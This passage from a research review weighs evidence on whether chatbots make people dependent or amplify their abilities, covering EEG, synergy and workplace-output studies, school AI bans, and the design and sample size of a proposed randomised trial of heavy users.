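- The researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes. With the usual threshold, about 50 of those would look significant even if the groups didn't differ at all. The paper mentions a correction for this but doesn't make clear how or where the researchers applied it.
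- The paper counts "significant connections", meaning links that were stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of them doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. By this count, the ChatGPT group was ahead of the group without tools in the beta rhythm.

The fourth session matters most for dependency because it is the only one in which people used to ChatGPT had to write without it. They showed reduced alpha and beta connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. Kosmyna made a stronger claim to Time about their earlier essays: "you basically didn't integrate any of it into your memory networks".

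That is a lot to conclude from 18 people in two groups. They were rewriting essays on topics they had already covered, so familiarity could have changed both their brain activity and their effort. A control group that wrote without tools all four times and also returned to an old topic would have shown how much. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself about this session. Its results section reports that the people who had given up ChatGPT quoted more accurately than those who had just started using it, but its discussion reports the opposite.

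Time reports that in the session, people who had previously written alone and were now given ChatGPT showed more connectivity across all the rhythms. If more connectivity means more thinking, ChatGPT made these people think more, which doesn't fit a simple story of harm. Writing first and consulting the AI afterwards may help, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of returning to a familiar topic with a new tool.

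News of the study spread quickly, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumber" or causes "brain rot" or "harm". Their *Your Brain on ChatGPT* project page calls the findings preliminary and lists limits, including a small sample from a few neighbouring universities. Both pages respond to the press coverage but don't address the statistical criticisms. Their caution also contrasts with the paper, which has "cognitive debt" in its title and says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" over four months.

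### From minutes to years

The MIT study's sessions were spread over four months, but the ChatGPT group wrote only three essays with ChatGPT before the swap. The programmers had AI for 35 minutes at most, and the people solving fractions had it for about ten minutes. In all three studies, the researchers tested people almost immediately.

Liu and colleagues suggest that using AI shifts people's sense of how long a task should take. If so, the shift may be brief. Drivers who leave a motorway often feel that they are crawling at 30 miles an hour, but the feeling passes within minutes, even for people who have driven on motorways for years. The researchers did not test anyone hours or days later.

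The effect could also build up. A student who avoids struggling with fractions today may find algebra harder next year, ask for more help, and practise even less. Liu and colleagues worry about this spiral, and a ten-minute experiment can't rule it out. But nobody can estimate its size by multiplying the short-term effect by the number of sessions. If each session lowered the score by another 6 points, as in the second experiment, a person who started at 77% would be unable to solve any fractions after 13 sessions, which is absurd.

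Losing an established skill probably takes longer than any of these experiments lasted, so they would not have detected the loss even if it were common. In ordinary life, people also choose which tasks to hand over to AI, keep practising others, and may change their habits when they notice a problem. To measure the long-term effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without AI for months, then take it away and test everyone more than once.

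## People working with AI compared with people and AI working alone

Taking the AI away can reveal dependency, but it can't test whether AI amplifies people's intelligence, because any amplification happens while they are using it. The usual evidence for amplification is that people do better with AI than without it, but that gain could come entirely from the AI. To show synergy, researchers also have to find that people working with AI do better than the AI alone.

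### Beating the person and beating the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe experiments in which people classified pictures of birds and looked for fake hotel reviews. The set-up was the same for both tasks, and so was the AI's accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Assisted gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
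| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The AI was more useful for the hotel reviews than for the birds, judging by assisted gain. But people would have scored 73% on the reviews if they had accepted all its suggestions, so using their own judgement lowered their score by 4 points. With the birds, people and AI together scored higher than either did alone.

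Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than chatbots. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's advice. That would explain the bird and hotel review results, although the analysis only shows a pattern across experiments.

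AI has improved a lot since then, but the average result has not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

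Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone, so the other 91% can't show synergy. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the models in it are probably well behind today's. Comparing the combined score with the higher solo score sets the bar slightly too high, because luck helps determine which solo score is higher. With 50 people in each group, this adds at most about 0.08 standard deviations, too little to explain the shortfall.

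Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which means people could overrule the AI when it was right. Dividing the task avoids some of these mistakes, though Vaccaro and colleagues note that the experiments with divided tasks may have differed in other ways.

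Negative synergy suggests, if anything, that people should have relied on the AI more, so it isn't a sign of dependency. But it is a problem for the stronger amplifier claim, that human judgement and AI do better together than either does alone. As AI improves, it will more often be the better of the two, and people will have less to add.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

These averages hide differences between people. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) looked at whether some people are better than others at working with AI, and whether they are the same people who do well alone. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person typically answered about three questions alone, then about nine with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model.

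Comparing each person's two percentages would be misleading, because some questions were harder than others. Someone who got the hard ones with the AI would seem to gain nothing from it. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a common method in large-scale testing. It puts each question's difficulty and each person's ability on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, a person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a person whose ability is one point higher has a 73% chance.

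Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and estimated them together with the difficulty of the questions. This model was better at predicting answers not used to fit it than a model with one ability per person.

Ability alone and ability with AI correlated at 0.34. With that correlation, the better of two people working alone would also be the better one with AI about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the abilities were unrelated. But the correlation was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to measure. That would raise the 61% to about 72%, so the two abilities may be less distinct than the 0.34 suggests. Even if the true correlation were 0.79, the top of the plausible range for that group, 38% of the variance in ability with AI would still be unrelated to ability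 alone.

People averaged 55.5% alone. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o raised this by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. They call these gains synergy, but this report calls them assisted gains because they are comparisons with the person alone. There was also real synergy, since people working with either model outscored both people alone and the model alone. GPT-4o scored 71% alone, roughly 8 points below people working with it, and Llama scored only 39% alone.

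People improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, so some of the help went beyond copying. The improvement was enough to raise a 50% chance of a right answer to about 69%. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed older experiments in which 1,621 people received advice and an explanation from an AI but couldn't reply. These people did worse with the advice than without it on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may help people get past an AI's mistakes, though the two sets of experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. How well a model does "alone" also depends on how researchers prompt it, since a model that fails on a bare question may succeed once a user asks it to check its working.

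Both chatbots date from 2024. A current model might answer 98% of such questions correctly, so a person working with it could improve on that score by at most 2 percentage points. Researchers need harder tasks to find out what people add now.

The study also found that AI reduced the advantage of more skilled people instead of multiplying it. Each extra point of solo ability added only 0.46 of a point when people worked with AI, and the weakest people gained the most. This is partly because the strongest had less room to improve, but it also means that the AI was doing work that people would otherwise have done with their own skill. Skill at using AI, by contrast, helped more on questions the AI was good at.

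The researchers' main candidate for what makes someone good with AI is *perspective-taking*, or working out what the AI knows and writing prompts to suit. For example, a user might tell the chatbot which method they have already tried, since it can't otherwise know. The researchers used AI models to score people's prompts for signs of perspective-taking. People with higher scores tended to do better with AI, but their scores had no clear link to how well they did alone. The AI also gave the same person better replies on questions where they showed more perspective-taking.

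This is only a promising lead. The scores correlated at just 0.22 with the part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their solo ability, so they explain about 5% of the variation in it. Human raters barely agreed about which prompts showed perspective-taking. And since the scores come from the prompts, they may reflect how clear the prompts were, and clear prompts would get better replies even without perspective-taking. An experiment could test this by training some people in perspective-taking and others in writing clearly.

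Measuring how well people work with AI would be useful alongside a dependency score. Someone who does excellent work with a chatbot can get the same dependency score as someone who accepts its mistakes and overrules its correct answers, but they would score differently on a task done with AI.

Such a test would have to be much longer than this one. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because three solo questions are too few. Given the spread of abilities they found, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 40 questions with AI. A single session would also show only how good someone is now, with or without AI, and not whether using AI had changed them.

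### Output at work

Employers care more about how much work gets done than about multiple-choice questions. The best evidence from 2026 comes from software, where companies keep detailed records and AI is most advanced.

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to its code) per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

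AI's contribution to this increase is less certain. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. By their main estimate, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and AI may or may not have caused it. Output jumped by about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may also use AI more.

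The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the extra changes weren't just the same work split into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, which is reassuring, but somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse it, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so about nine times as many went without human review. AI reviewers covered many of these. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

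This is a large assisted gain, at least in the amount of code. It is unclear whether it is synergy, because nobody recorded what the AI would have done alone, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI. Nobody tested what the developers could still do without AI, either.

AI tools can also increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they finish. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished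 versions that other people can install.

Such a large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in releases. Suppose, for example, that a release takes ten weeks, four for coding and six for planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, coding takes about 1.4 weeks and the whole release about 7.4. The team can then publish about 35% more releases a year. Even if coding took no time, the team could publish only about 67% more.

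Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps increased, but total use of them didn't. The new apps may be worse, or users may need time to find them. So the same tools can seem to almost triple a developer's output, raise it by about a third, or make no difference, depending on whether researchers count commits, releases or use. Anyone who claims that AI has amplified people's work should say which measure they mean.

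### When the AI has the main ideas

Demirer and colleagues distinguish tools that make people more productive at a stage of the work from tools that take over the stage. Autocomplete helps a programmer write code, whereas an agent writes all of it and the programmer reviews it. In research, AI has begun to take over the stage that people considered their own.

The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as a group of towns to be joined by cables. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for one for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says his wife, Dana Moshkovitz,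 spent about two years on the problem. He quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it.

The assisted gain here is very large, since people working alone had failed for decades. But the synergy may be close to zero, at least for the main ideas, if the AI would have found them for anyone who asked.

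Ashby's picture of an amplifier, in which a small input controls a large output, doesn't help much with this case. The three researchers did make some selections, such as which problem to work on and whether to accept the proof. But if amplification is measured as the ratio of output to input, AI amplifies people most when they contribute almost nothing.

It is more useful to ask whether the results depend on who is using the AI. If skilled users get better results than unskilled ones from the same AI, it is amplifying their skill. If everyone gets the same result, the AI has replaced them for that part of the work. Riedl and Weidmann found some of both, since people's solo ability still mattered when they worked with AI, but only about half as much as when they worked alone.

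*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), also from that month, describes a case closer to amplification. Its author had already proved a result for networks in which every point connects directly to every other, and gave the proof to GPT-6 Astra, which extended the result to all networks. The author also suggested an approach to a related problem, based on a conversation with a colleague. Someone without that knowledge could not have given the AI the same start. However, the AI then found a better result with a different argument, so it might not have needed the author's proof.

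This kind of substitution doesn't immediately make anyone dependent. Khanna, Putterman and Song presumably know as much about algorithms as they did before. The risk is that later researchers may get less practice at coming up with ideas because AI does it first. Researchers can also hand checking over to AI. In the paper on minimum cuts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work of turning the proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

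### Whether it is fair to test people without their tools

Some philosophers would object to testing people without AI. In a 1998 paper, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their best-known example. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, writes down what he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address there and goes to the museum too.

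Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook should count as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They defend this with the *parity principle*, which *Extended active inference* quotes: if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside the head.

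If that is right, taking away Otto's notebook to test his memory is like testing Inga after removing part of her brain. He would do badly, but the test would not measure how well he normally thinks. Clark applied the idea to generative AI in a 2025 article. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* similarly treats a chatbot as something that can become part of how a student thinks, not only a tool the student consults afterwards. On this view, as on Engelbart's, a negative lasting effect reflects only the person's half of a system that works well as a whole.

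The objection is strong against anyone who counts only unaided performance as real. But Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, so they record what he had already learned. A chatbot produces claims and arguments that its user has never considered, and some of them are wrong.

*The extended hollowed mind* makes a related distinction between letting AI store facts or carry out a routine procedure and letting it do the reasoning that brings facts together. The first is often sensible, but people need to do the reasoning themselves to build their own understanding. This matters most for learners. Otto's notebook makes up for a memory he has lost, but a student who leaves every argument to a chatbot may never learn to judge one.

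Unaided skill also helps people catch the AI's errors. Riedl and Weidmann's results support this, because people who were better at working alone also did better with AI. But they also found that most of the remaining cases with GPT-4o where people switched from a right answer to a wrong one happened even though the AI's advice was correct, so people's own judgement adds mistakes too. As AI gets better, the benefit of catching its mistakes may shrink relative to the harm from the mistakes people add.

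Finally, people sometimes have to manage without the AI, for example when the service fails, the subscription becomes too expensive or the information is too confidential to share. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and how much is at stake.

### A pharmacist with and without AI

Both views can be tested with the example of a pharmacist who checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Suppose that out of every 100 dangerous prescriptions, a well-trained pharmacist catches 80 alone and the AI catches 95 alone. After some years of using the AI, the same pharmacist catches only 70 unaided, and a newcomer who has always had the AI catches only 40. The five prescriptions the AI misses are hard. The well-trained pharmacist catches two of them at first and one after years of using the AI, while the newcomer catches none. If a faulty update means the AI catches only 50,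 it starts to miss ordinary cases too. Each pharmacist catches those at their usual unaided rate if they still check the prescriptions themselves.

| Dangerous prescriptions caught out of 100 (invented) | AI working | No AI | AI faulty, pharmacist checks | AI faulty, pharmacist doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill intact | 97 | 80 | 90 | 50 |
| Skill weakened | 96 | 70 | 85 | 50 |
| Skill never learned | 95 | 40 | 70 | 50 |

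The first column supports the view of Clark and Chalmers. A 10-point drop in an unaided test means only a 1-point drop for patients on a normal day, and even the newcomer does much better than a well-trained pharmacist who refuses to use AI. The pharmacist with weakened skill would do worse overall than one who never used AI only if the service were unavailable more than 60% of the time. For the newcomer, the figure is about 27%. A pharmacy that banned AI to protect its staff's skills would put patients at risk.

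The other columns support their critics. When the AI is unavailable or faulty, the differences between the pharmacists become much larger, and mistakes could kill people. The newcomer also adds nothing to the AI's 95 on a normal day, so in that job the AI has replaced the person's skill rather than amplified it. A pharmacy could reasonably use AI for every prescription and still maintain its staff's skills by having them practise without it.

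The last column is the most worrying, and an unaided test would completely fail to detect the problem. Pharmacists' skill makes no difference if they stop checking what the AI has approved. This is plausible, since Lee and colleagues' survey found that people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. Even a pharmacist whose skill was intact would then be dependent, in the sense of being less willing to do a task without the chatbot. To detect this, researchers would have to see what pharmacists do when the AI is wrong and nobody has warned them.

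## What the cases share, and a study that could settle the question

The studies described so far fall into seven designs, and each leaves at least one explanation open.

| Design | What researchers measured | AI available at the test? | AI use randomised? | Duration | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time surveys of AI use and thinking | People's ratings of themselves | No test | No | One sitting | Self-image, confounders, reverse causation |
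| Dependency score with a critical-thinking test | Questionnaire answers and correct answers | Sometimes | No | One sitting | Confounders, reverse causation |
| PISA 2025 | Reported use and test scores | No | No | One test | Weaker students seeking help |
| Classroom trials | Tests, exams or grades | Usually not | Access only | Four lessons to two years | Effects of heavy use, loss of existing skills |
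| Laboratory experiments that remove the AI | Unaided work soon afterwards | No | Yes | Minutes to a few sessions | Missed practice, less effort, a passing jolt |
| Comparisons of people, AI and both together | Scores alone and together | Yes | Often | Usually one session | Any lasting effect on the person |
| Records of output at work | Code written and released | Yes | No | Up to about two years | Unaided skill, differences between users |

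The studies that controlled people's AI use were brief or involved a tutor that many students hardly used. In the studies of heavy users, people chose their own habits. None of these studies randomly assigned heavy users to change their habits for several months and then tested them both with and without AI.

Researchers can also get a partial answer without randomising anyone, by surveying the same people over time or by using natural experiments, in which an outage or a ban takes the AI away.

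### Surveys that follow the same people

Researchers who survey people several times can use a *cross-lagged model* to ask whether dependency comes before weak thinking or after it. Suppose they measure students' dependency and test scores in September and again in June. The model predicts June test scores from September test scores and dependency. If dependent students end up with lower scores than others who started at the same level, that suggests dependency came first. The model also predicts June dependency from the same two September measures, so researchers can see whether weak students become more dependent.

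The method's main weakness is that stable differences between people can produce false effects. Suppose dependency and confidence don't affect each other, and half the variation in students' scores on each comes from lasting differences between them and half from how they feel that day. Suppose also that the lasting parts correlate at −0.5, perhaps because anxious students are less confident and also want more reassurance. An ordinary cross-lagged model would still show that students one SD higher in dependency in September were about 0.13 SD less confident in June, after allowing for their September confidence. One September score measures a student's usual confidence imprecisely, so the dependency score adds some information about it. The model would also show an equally large false effect of confidence on dependency.

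Lasting differences on this scale are realistic. They made up 38% to 47% of the variation in each measure in *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching*, a study with three surveys.

A *random-intercept* cross-lagged model reduces this problem by comparing people with themselves. It requires at least three surveys to estimate each person's usual reliance on AI and usual confidence. It can then show whether students who rely on AI more than usual in April are less confident than usual in September.

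Du and Yu (2026) used this version in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, surveying 387 students of Chinese language and literature four times between February and November 2025. The students rated how much they relied on AI for creative writing and how confident they were in their own ability to write well. When a student's confidence fell one SD below its usual level, their reliance at the next survey was about 0.28 SD above its usual level. The effect of reliance on later confidence was about a third as large (−0.085 SD) and could have been due to chance.

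Reliance may still harm confidence. Du and Yu calculate that a study of this size would detect such a small effect only 53% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 700 students. Among the 298 students who answered all four surveys, the effect was slightly larger and statistically significant.

The stronger result is good evidence for reverse causation, in which students turn to AI because they have lost confidence. If so, taking the chatbot away would not restore their confidence. But both measures were self-reports, and a student can lose confidence without getting worse at writing.

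*From Tool to Crutch* has the opposite emphasis. It surveyed 356 PhD students at nine Chinese universities three times between March 2024 and January 2025. Students who depended more on AI were later less confident in their academic abilities, by 0.17 to 0.24 SD for each SD of dependence, and less innovative, by 0.25 to 0.27 SD. The abstract describes an ordinary cross-lagged analysis, so lasting differences between students could explain much of this. In the invented example above, a correlation of −0.7 between the lasting parts would produce a false effect of −0.20.

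Whether a study finds an effect can depend on its statistical model. Using the ordinary model, *Student engagement and self-regulated learning across standard and AI-enhanced flipped learning* found that students' engagement affected how well they later managed their own learning. The random-intercept version didn't confirm this, though it was hard to estimate with three surveys.

The study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression came before AI dependence has the same weakness, because it had only two surveys. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the adolescents in the spring and autumn terms of 2022, so most or all of the answers came before ChatGPT was released. Its questions covered AI in general, including voice assistants and social robots, and the results may not apply to today's chatbots.

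Surveying people several times also doesn't help if each survey measures something different. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* (Liu, Gu and Shi, 2026) measured dependence in January, avoidance of unpleasant feelings in March and anxiety in June. Without an earlier measure of anxiety, the study couldn't show whether anxiety had changed, and it doesn't claim that dependence caused anything.

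None of these studies of dependency included a scored critical-thinking test. *Three-wave cross-lagged model on the correlations between critical thinking skills* gave one to 204 people, but it examined AI-assisted writing, not dependency. A better study would give at least 700 people both a dependency questionnaire and a scored critical-thinking test on four or more occasions. Even then, other factors that change over time could distort the results. For example, a hard course might lower students' scores in October and lead them to rely on a chatbot in November, and the low scores would wrongly appear to have caused the reliance.

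### Outages and school bans

Chatbot outages happen for reasons unrelated to any user's ability, so researchers could compare students who had an assignment due during an outage with students in the same course who had one due the day before. This would deal with most confounders, but it would measure only how much performance drops when the chatbot is removed, and that drop would be large even for a harmless tool. Outages are also short, and many people would switch to a rival chatbot.

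Bans last longer, and on 2 September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles each announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for school pupils. New York City's applies up to 8th grade (ages 13 to 14) and covers nearly 600,000 children (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles's blocks generative AI on school devices for all of the district's roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

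Comparing 8th grade in New York, where the moratorium applies, with 9th grade, where it doesn't, would be a weak test because students' access to AI at school differs little between the two. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) reports that schools block ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade. High schools may only run pilots of five approved tools, for at most 50,000 students. New limits on screen time also began this year and apply only up to 8th grade, so any difference between the grades could be due to those limits instead of the moratorium.

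Comparing whole school districts would work better. If average scores rose by 4 points in Los Angeles over the year and by 1 point in similar districts without a ban, the estimated effect would be 3 points. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, cancels out any constant differences between the districts, such as in their levels of poverty. It assumes that without the ban, scores in Los Angeles would have changed by as much as they did in the other districts. It helps that the ban surprised even the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*), because few schools can have changed their teaching in advance. But Los Angeles is only one district, and it had also restricted screen time earlier in the summer. Researchers would need many comparison districts to see how often a 3-point difference arises without any ban.

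The effect is also likely to be tiny, because the bans don't reach phones and home computers, as Ross (2026) notes in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*. Suppose one student in five uses chatbots heavily, a year of this lowers their test scores by 0.2 SD, and blocking school devices removes a quarter of their use. If the harm is proportional to use, the ban would raise the average score by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01 SD. No comparison of a few districts could detect that, so we would learn little about heavy reliance from a finding of "no effect".

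Two comparisons within New York are more promising. Hidalgo reports that the city has dropped more than 38 classroom programs or switched off their AI features. Researchers could compare how scores changed in schools that had used those programs a lot and in schools that hadn't. The screen-time limits apply to both groups, so their effects would mostly cancel out.

The high-school pilots offer the other. Any high school can apply, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, and officials review each application individually. Schools that apply probably have keener teachers, so comparing them with the rest would be misleading. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and turn the pilots into a randomised trial. It would test only light use, since students spend 15 minutes a week on one of the tools and 20 on another.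 The city plans only a "limited" evaluation, and its advisory group will report in April 2027, before the school year ends.

### A trial for heavy users

To find out what heavy reliance does, researchers should start with people who already rely heavily on chatbots and randomly change what some of them do. University students are a practical choice because they take supervised exams and universities hold their earlier marks. The trial could recruit students whose chat histories show that they use a chatbot for coursework at least five days a week, and assign them to one of three groups for a term:

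- *Continue:* they use chatbots as they normally would.
- *Hints only:* they use a version of the same chatbot that explains ideas, gives hints and comments on their work, but doesn't produce work to hand in.
- *Stop:* they do their coursework without a chatbot.

Researchers would assign students separately within each course, so that the groups had the same teachers and exams. They would take these measurements:

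| Measurement | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency score | Start and end | The LLM-D12, plus a scale that covers loss of control |
| Logged use | All term | Chat histories from accounts that the researchers provide |
| Prior ability | Start | Earlier exam marks |
| Unaided critical thinking | Start, end and two weeks later | Different versions of a long test, under supervision |
| Assisted critical thinking | End | Harder tasks with a chatbot, which the AI also does alone |
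| Course knowledge | End | Marks from supervised exams |
| Willingness to work alone | End | A short task with a small bonus for not using the chatbot |

The assisted tasks have to be hard enough that a current chatbot's answers can be improved. Students might, for example, judge a long planning dispute with conflicting reports. In some tasks, the researchers would plant an error in the chatbot's answer without warning, to see which students check it. They would tell the students afterwards.

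The "continue" group loses its chatbot on the day of the first test, while the "stop" group has had a term to get used to working alone. To separate a loss of skill from the effect of suddenly losing a tool, researchers would ask everyone to do without chatbots for the next two weeks, perhaps during a vacation, and then test them again. They could also pay for correct answers on a randomly chosen half of each test, to separate skill from effort.

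This design can't measure every effect chatbots have already had on heavy users. If heavy users lost a skill two years ago and need more than a term to recover it, both the "continue" and "stop" groups will still lack it, and the trial will show no difference. As a partial check, the researchers could test light users who had the same exam marks before they started university. That comparison wouldn't be randomised, so it would be weaker evidence.

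### Results that would count for each side

The researchers should publish their predictions before the trial starts, because otherwise both camps could claim that almost any result supports their view. The main outcome would be the difference in unaided critical thinking between the "continue" and "stop" groups at the delayed test. A reasonable threshold for a difference that matters is 0.2 SD, since a drop of that size would move an average student to about the 42nd percentile.

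| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Continue" scores lower unaided at both tests | Dependency, through lost or unlearned skill |
| "Continue" scores lower at the first test only | A passing disruption |
| Unaided scores match, but "continue" more often turns down the bonus for working alone | Dependency, through unwillingness |
| Many in "stop" try to give up chatbots and can't | Dependency, through loss of control |
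| Unaided scores differ by less than 0.2 SD, with an assisted gain and no sign of unwillingness or loss of control | Neutral tool |
| "Continue" scores higher unaided, with an assisted gain | Amplifier, in the full sense |
| The estimate is too uncertain to rule out either zero or 0.2 SD | No verdict |

More than one verdict could be right. Students might keep their skills but become unwilling to use them, or most students might benefit while a minority lost control of their chatbot use.

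The results for critical thinking and exams could also differ, because one term may be too short to change a general skill. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) found no change in Watson-Glaser test scores over a semester in which students used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", though with 14 students and no control group this is very weak evidence. If exam marks fell in the "continue" group but critical thinking scores didn't, the right conclusion would be that chatbots stopped students learning the course material, not that they weakened students' thinking in general.

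The "hints only" group tests the view that everything depends on how people use a chatbot. If that group scored as well as the "stop" group and better than the "continue" group, the result would be randomised evidence for that view, which it now lacks. If it scored as badly as the "continue" group, asking only for hints would not protect users.

The trial would also show whether dependency questionnaires measure dependency. If they do, students with high scores at the start should gain more from stopping than students with low scores. If both groups gain equally, or neither gains, a high score may mean little more than that a student likes using the chatbot.

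### How many people it would need

Researchers usually want at least 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. By that standard, a survey needs about 146 people to detect a correlation of −0.23, the strongest correlation between dependency and critical thinking that is consistent with the Indonesian study's results. It needs about 780 to detect −0.10, roughly the correlation that PISA's figures on drafting imply. A survey of 780 students is cheap, but it would only establish that the correlation exists.

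For a trial with two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SDs)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.2 SD, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 people per group. An effect half that size would require four times as many people.

Testing people at the start greatly reduces the number needed. If scores at the start correlate at 0.7 with scores at the end, they account for 0.7² = 49% of the variation in the final scores, so researchers need only 51% as many people, or about 200 per group instead of 392. A correlation of 0.7 seems achievable with a good test. In *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, a study of 372 medical students, scores on medical critical thinking predicted the next round's scores with coefficients of 0.71 and 0.74.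 A short, noisy test would have a lower correlation, so the study would need more people.

But 200 people per group wouldn't reliably show that a chatbot is a neutral tool. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate. Even if the true effect were zero, the whole interval would fall between −0.2 and 0.2 SD only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 270 people per group.

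Secret AI use and dropout raise the number of people needed again. If a fifth of the "stop" group went on using chatbots as before, an effect of 0.2 SD would shrink to a difference of 0.16 SD between the groups, and the trial would need 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56 times as many people. If a fifth of all participants also missed the final test, the trial would have to start with about 520 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 in all. That is more than in the Turkish trial but fewer than in the Sierra Leone trial.

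Even this many students might be too few to test the dependency questionnaire. If each extra SD on the questionnaire changed the effect of stopping by only 0.1 SD, detecting that change would take about four times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. The students would also all be heavy users with fairly similar scores, which would make the change harder to detect.

### Dropout and secret AI use

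Studies this long often lose many participants. Du and Yu lost 23% of their students over nine months, and Huang and colleagues lost about a quarter of their adolescents between two school terms. The adolescents who left had slightly different levels of anxiety, depression and AI dependence from those who stayed.

The danger in a trial is that more people leave one group than another. If the weakest fifth of the "stop" group quit because their courses are too hard without AI, and nobody leaves the "continue" group, the "stop" group's average score would rise by about 0.35 SD even if nobody had learned anything. That rise is larger than the effect the trial is meant to detect, and it would look like strong evidence of dependency. Adjusting for prior ability would remove part of the error, but it's much better to keep testing everyone, including people who have gone back to their chatbot.

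Holding the tests in class would help keep students in the study. In their study of anxiety, Liu and colleagues lost only two of more than 1,450 students over three surveys. They collected answers during scheduled classes, gave two marks of course credit to students who completed all three surveys, and offered other tasks to anyone who preferred not to take part.

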